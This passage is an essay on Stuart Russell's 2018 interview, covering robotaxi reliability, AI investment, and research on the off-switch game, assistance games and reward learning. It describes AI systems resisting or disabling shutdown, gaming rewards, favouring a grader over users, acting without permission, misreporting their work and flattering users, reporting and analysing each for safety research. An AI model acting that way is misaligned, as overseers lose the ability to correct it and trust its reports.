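Chinese companies operate on a comparable scale. Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had around 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026. American reporting rules don't cover their rides in China, so the earlier comparison with human drivers can't include them.

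When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can request help from remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a route but don't steer. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for such help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is one every 25,000 seconds or so. By this measure, the cars reach little more than four nines of reliability in driving without help, compared with ten nines in avoiding serious injury.

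Stopping to ask for help makes up much of that difference. Russell told the story of the girl on the bicycle as an example of failure. The car stopped because it had no rule for her, and the engineers went home to write one. Waymo has built a commercial service in which a car can stop, get advice quickly and carry on. This works less well on a freeway, where stopping is dangerous.

### Argo, Cruise and the fear of another AI winter

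Russell told audiences in 2018 that data was less "the new oil" than "the new snake oil" (23:11). He feared a visible failure in self-driving cars, and there have been two since. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, large-scale robotaxis were still a long way off.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

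Neither closure caused a general loss of confidence in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks after Argo closed, which soon gave investors a much stronger reason to fund the field. Self-driving cars were no longer AI's most prominent application, so their failures did less damage. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, had disappointed many companies at about the same time.

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October, but it has yet to show that robotaxis can be profitable. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet as a whole made an operating profit of $40.6 billion, so it can afford to wait, and few of Waymo's early competitors had an owner that rich.

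Russell repeated his warning in February 2026, this time about a $3 trillion bubble across the AI industry, according to Infinity Compliance. AI shares have since fallen. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) put the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 on 4 December, more than 12% below its October record. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Alphabet lost $482 billion of market value in one day at the end of October, although analysts blamed its search business.

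Customers are still buying and companies are still investing, so the fall in share prices is not yet an AI winter. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Alphabet's capital spending, most of it on computing for AI, rose from $24 billion to $51.4 billion over a similar period. If Russell's warning comes true, spending on that scale is a more likely cause than self-driving cars.

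## Machines that are unsure what people want

Fridman asks about the control problem (36:44), which is how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. Russell starts with a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines in check by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't allow it (37:49). As he wrote in 2016, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Even without a survival instinct, a machine with an objective has a reason to stay on, because it can achieve very little once it is off.

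Engineers normally build a machine to maximize whatever objective they give it. Russell calls the danger in this the King Midas problem (39:14), after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his family. Russell's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Russell thinks it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could correctly write down in advance everything humanity cares about (41:10). A machine that is certain of a wrong objective will carry on even when people tell it to stop, because it doesn't treat their protests as relevant.

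He therefore wants the machine to treat its objective as unknown and learn about it from what people choose (43:07). An order to stop is then evidence that the machine has misjudged what they want.

### Learning an objective from behaviour

Russell had been working on part of this for two decades. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour that maximizes it. They found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. To choose among reward functions, they used a rule of thumb, favouring those under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives.

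Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that inferring a person's objective is not enough. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. People also teach badly if they just go about their business while the robot watches. The paper proposed what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible objectives, and updates it as the person acts.

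In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A machine that began with no idea of their tastes would learn from this only that they prefer paperclips, so it would make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04, but a machine that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either as a goal.

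### The off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues applied the same idea to Turing's suggestion. Suppose a machine believes its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If it acts, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the plan and lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, an owner who never makes mistakes will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the machine does best for its owner by leaving the owner in control of the switch.

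Real owners make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring yields 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. Deferring is better than acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46%. The machine is so unsure that asking the owner is worthwhile even if the owner is wrong quite often.

The margin shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident. If the plan is good with probability p, and p is high enough that acting is better than switching off, deferring is better only if e is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

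| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless owner | Owner's error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain that its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, and loses if there is any chance that the owner will stop it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues proved more generally that a machine has a positive incentive to leave the switch working if the person chooses rationally and the machine is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. The person's choice must depend on whether the plan is good, because a switch that went off at random would give the machine no reason to preserve it.

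Deferring is not always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also found that designers who make a machine as unsure as possible for the sake of safety make it less useful, because it is then less confident than its evidence warrants. The loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the central point about uncertainty with a proof that, when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

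### Mistakes, confidence and faulty models

The machine has to know how often people err, but it can't learn this from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treated behaviour as the product of two unknowns: what a person wants and how they turn wants into actions. The same chess moves could come from a good player who wants to win or a perfectly incompetent player who wants to lose. More observation doesn't help, since both explanations predict every move equally well.

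Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd explanations are simpler. In the off-switch example, an owner who presses the switch correctly 90% of the time behaves exactly like one with the opposite wishes who gets it wrong 90% of the time. A machine that assigned both explanations equal probability would learn nothing about the owner's wishes from how the owner used the switch.

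Their remedy is to build in assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. This makes the objection less damaging in practice than in theory, especially for machines that learn from text, where people often explain their motives and regret their errors. But the assumptions can't come from observed choices, so Russell's plan needs more outside input than it seems to in the interview.

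A second difficulty remains even if the machine interprets people correctly. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls it the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine has a reason to learn what people want, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues acknowledged that a machine with another source of information might even disable its switch first, then learn what it needs and decide. In the example above, if the owner errs 10% of the time, deferring yields 5.7. If the machine could find out for certain whether the plan is good, disabling the switch and investigating would yield 6, after subtracting 1 for the investigation.

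The usual reply is that a machine that has really learned what people want no longer needs an off switch, and is right to overrule a toddler. This holds only if the machine's confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when it isn't. One action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the faulty machine value the disastrous action at +54. The faulty machine takes that action whatever the person says, and ignores an order to shut down. It is still uncertain about what the person wants, but going ahead scores better under both of the possibilities it considers.

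Carey prefers a shutdown command that engineers hard-code and check separately from the rest of the system. In his example, this makes the expected result positive again, but only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which the command works. If the faulty machine can avoid that situation, it does. Hard-coding is therefore a useful backup safeguard, but it isn't a complete solution either.

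*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine in an assistance game obeys a shutdown order. Among other things, the person must never ask for shutdown unnecessarily, and the machine must know everything the person has observed. Few real situations would meet both conditions. The prior is also a weak point. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published a month before the interview, says the assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior over rewards. That is easier, because a broad prior can include the right reward without anyone knowing which one it is. But if the prior leaves out something people care about, the machine can't learn it.

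### An assistant that builds houses

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with about ten possible objectives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Russell and Dragan are co-authors.

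Their program extends AlphaZero. Its network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The program then looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and rates them by the houses it has estimated to be likely. A standard learning method without this separate prediction step had learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

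In tests with simulated people, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved only four actions. Laidlaw and his colleagues then had 16 people each build one house alone, with each of the two programs, and with an expert human helper. The participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and the human's at 4.0. They were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

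Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the finished assistant did just as well with its search switched off.

The researchers also tried rewarding an assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. A shared reward removes that incentive. But building a house is an unusually well-defined goal, because the blueprint specifies every block. The study also didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off, or compare it with a full version of the training from human feedback that language models receive. Laidlaw and his colleagues sketch how the method could be applied to language models but leave the work itself for the future.

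### What language models do instead

Developers began training language models on human feedback on a large scale a few years after the interview. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the network scores highly. Inferring an objective from human choices is close to what Russell wanted. But the score then becomes a fixed objective, which he warned against, and the training does not lead the language model to treat it as a fallible guess.

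Laidlaw and colleagues point out that judges can be fooled, so training can reward answers that only look helpful. They also note that the method usually rewards one reply at a time, which discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so fooling them does not increase it.

Language models have made King Midas's mistake less likely. They have been trained on enough text to infer that someone who asks for everything to turn to gold doesn't mean to include food. But training may not make a model pursue what people want, even if the model can infer it.

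Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this gap in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they believed the grader wanted. The run included no safety training, so the result doesn't measure how released models behave, but it does show that reinforcement learning can push a model towards doing what it believes its grader wants.

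Russell hoped that uncertainty would make machines check with people before acting, but developers still struggle to get this behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become worse at checking, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model would continue with tasks without asking permission, and it wasn't always honest about what it had done. Pearl stresses that this was poor behaviour rather than a machine going rogue. Nobody has shown that the reward caused it, but a model that was properly unsure of its user's wishes would have had a reason to ask.

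Nobody has proved that any leading AI model benefits people. OpenAI caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults by testing it, and testing can only find faults in the situations testers think to try. AI now writes machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems, so a lack of mathematical skill is no longer the main obstacle. A proof of benefit needs a precise statement of what benefits people and an accurate model of how they behave, and nobody has either.

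### Feeds and flattery

Russell's example of a badly chosen objective was the social media feed that earns more clicks by making its users more extreme. The field evidence for this is mixed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which fits Russell's assumption that the algorithm holds people's attention, but the researchers found no significant change in their political polarization. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, and the experiment can't show what the feeds had done before it began.

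Chatbots match his argument more closely. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) then measured how flattery affects users. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

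Together these findings support most of Russell's argument, namely that a system trained on approval can change the people who use it and be rewarded further for doing so. They don't establish his stronger claim that such systems push people towards whatever makes them easiest to predict.

### From "not feasible" to a conditional ban

In 2018 Russell said that stopping AI would be "really hard to do", that he wasn't proposing it as feasible, and that properly controlled AI could be incredibly beneficial (1:14:26). In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

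He has changed what he asks of governments, but this is less of a reversal than it looks, because the 2025 statement sets conditions for building superintelligence and doesn't ban it forever. He told Handelsblatt this in January 2026, and added that companies should have to prove that their systems are safe and benefit people. The following month, according to Fortune (2026), he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

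After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Russell argued against the goal of perfect alignment, though his remarks can seem at first to abandon the 2018 proposal altogether. The Information's headline was *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a longer account in Ukrainian. In it, Russell said that people imagine the only solution is a machine that is perfectly aligned with them and knows exactly what they want, and he called that goal unattainable. He regretted having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014, objected to the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run, and used the King Midas story again.

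InternetUA's account is second-hand and translated, so Russell's exact wording is uncertain. The substance matches what he told Fridman eight years earlier, that nobody could specify the objective in advance and the machine should therefore keep learning it. The headline makes his long-held premise sound like a new admission of defeat.

In the same interview he criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, according to InternetUA. He wanted governments to certify models before release instead, as they do passenger aircraft. This would be a stricter version of the staged trials he suggested in 2018. Certification would face the same obstacle as a proof of benefit. As he told Handelsblatt, "safe" is fairly easy to define for an aircraft but hard to define for AI. Until someone can define it for AI, requiring companies to prove safety before release would in practice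 work much like a ban.
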